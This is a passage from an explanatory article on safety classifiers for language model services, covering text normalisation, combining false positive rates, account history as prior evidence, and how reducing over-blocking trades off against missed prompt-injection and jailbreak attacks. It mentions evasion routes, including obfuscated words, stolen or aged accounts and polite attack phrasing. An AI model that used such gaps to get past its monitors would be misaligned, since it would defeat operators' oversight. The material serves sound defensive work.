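Normalisation causes fewer errors if the service applies it only to a copy of the input and gives the main model the original. If the normalised copy triggers a flag, a stronger guard model can compare both versions to assess whether the writer was hiding a word or using ordinary notation.

Cleaning a message takes little compute, but each extra check adds a chance of error. If the service blocks a message whenever either version is flagged, its false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of originals and 0.4% of cleaned copies could block up to 0.7% of harmless messages. The service can avoid most of that increase by using the cleaned copy's flag only to request a second review.

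Account history also helps, because it changes how suspicious the text of a request must be to justify blocking it. Suppose the operator blocks a request when the odds that it is harmful are above 1 to 50. Before reading the text, the operator might put the odds at 1 to 10,000 for a new account and 1 to 100,000 for an account with years of ordinary use. If the text raises those odds 500-fold, they become 1 to 20 for the new account and 1 to 200 for the established one. The filter should therefore block the request from the new account but allow the same request from the established one.

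If a filter considers account history, new users and people who avoid accounts for privacy would meet more false positives than established customers. Attackers can also steal or buy an old account, or behave well on their own until they are ready to attack. An operator can reduce these problems by using history only for ambiguous requests and blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone.

### Whether fewer false positives mean more missed attacks

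When an operator reduces false positives by changing only the filter's threshold, more attacks nearly always get through. The exception is when no attack scores between the old threshold and the new one.

Changing the classifier, unlike moving the threshold, can change the order in which texts rank. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless question about ignoring a warning a score of 0.9 and a politely worded attack 0.4. Any threshold that catches the attack also flags the question. If retraining changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 corrects both errors. A filter that relies on surface features can also miss harmful text that lacks them, so the same shortcut may cause both mistakes. Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard partly for this reason. It scores the whole text instead of producing a single verdict.

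Making a classifier rely less on shortcuts can reduce false positives but also cause it to miss more attacks. Li and Liu tested a standard method for doing this and their own method on the same classifier. The standard method lowered the false positive rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. Their own method achieved a slightly lower false positive rate and still caught 77.4% of attacks. The word "ignore" can help identify attacks even though it also appears in harmless text, so a classifier that stops using it needs a better way to tell the two apart. The extra harmless sentences in Li and Liu's method helped the classifier learn when the word signals an attack.

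Anthropic's exchange classifier refused less often than the older pair of classifiers and probably missed fewer attacks. Replacing the small first-stage classifier with the probe seemed to lower the rate of vulnerabilities again, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. Anthropic accepted the increase, which came with a much larger reduction in compute. A change can also increase both false positives and missed attacks, as some of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested against deliberate triggering did.

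Better classifiers usually require more compute or training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, at a fixed false positive rate, larger classifiers and those trained on more examples generally caught more attacks. A company that can't afford to run a large classifier on every request can run it on the few that a cheap check flags. If it uses only the cheap check, it may have to choose between blocking more harmless requests and missing more attacks, even though a better filter could reduce both.
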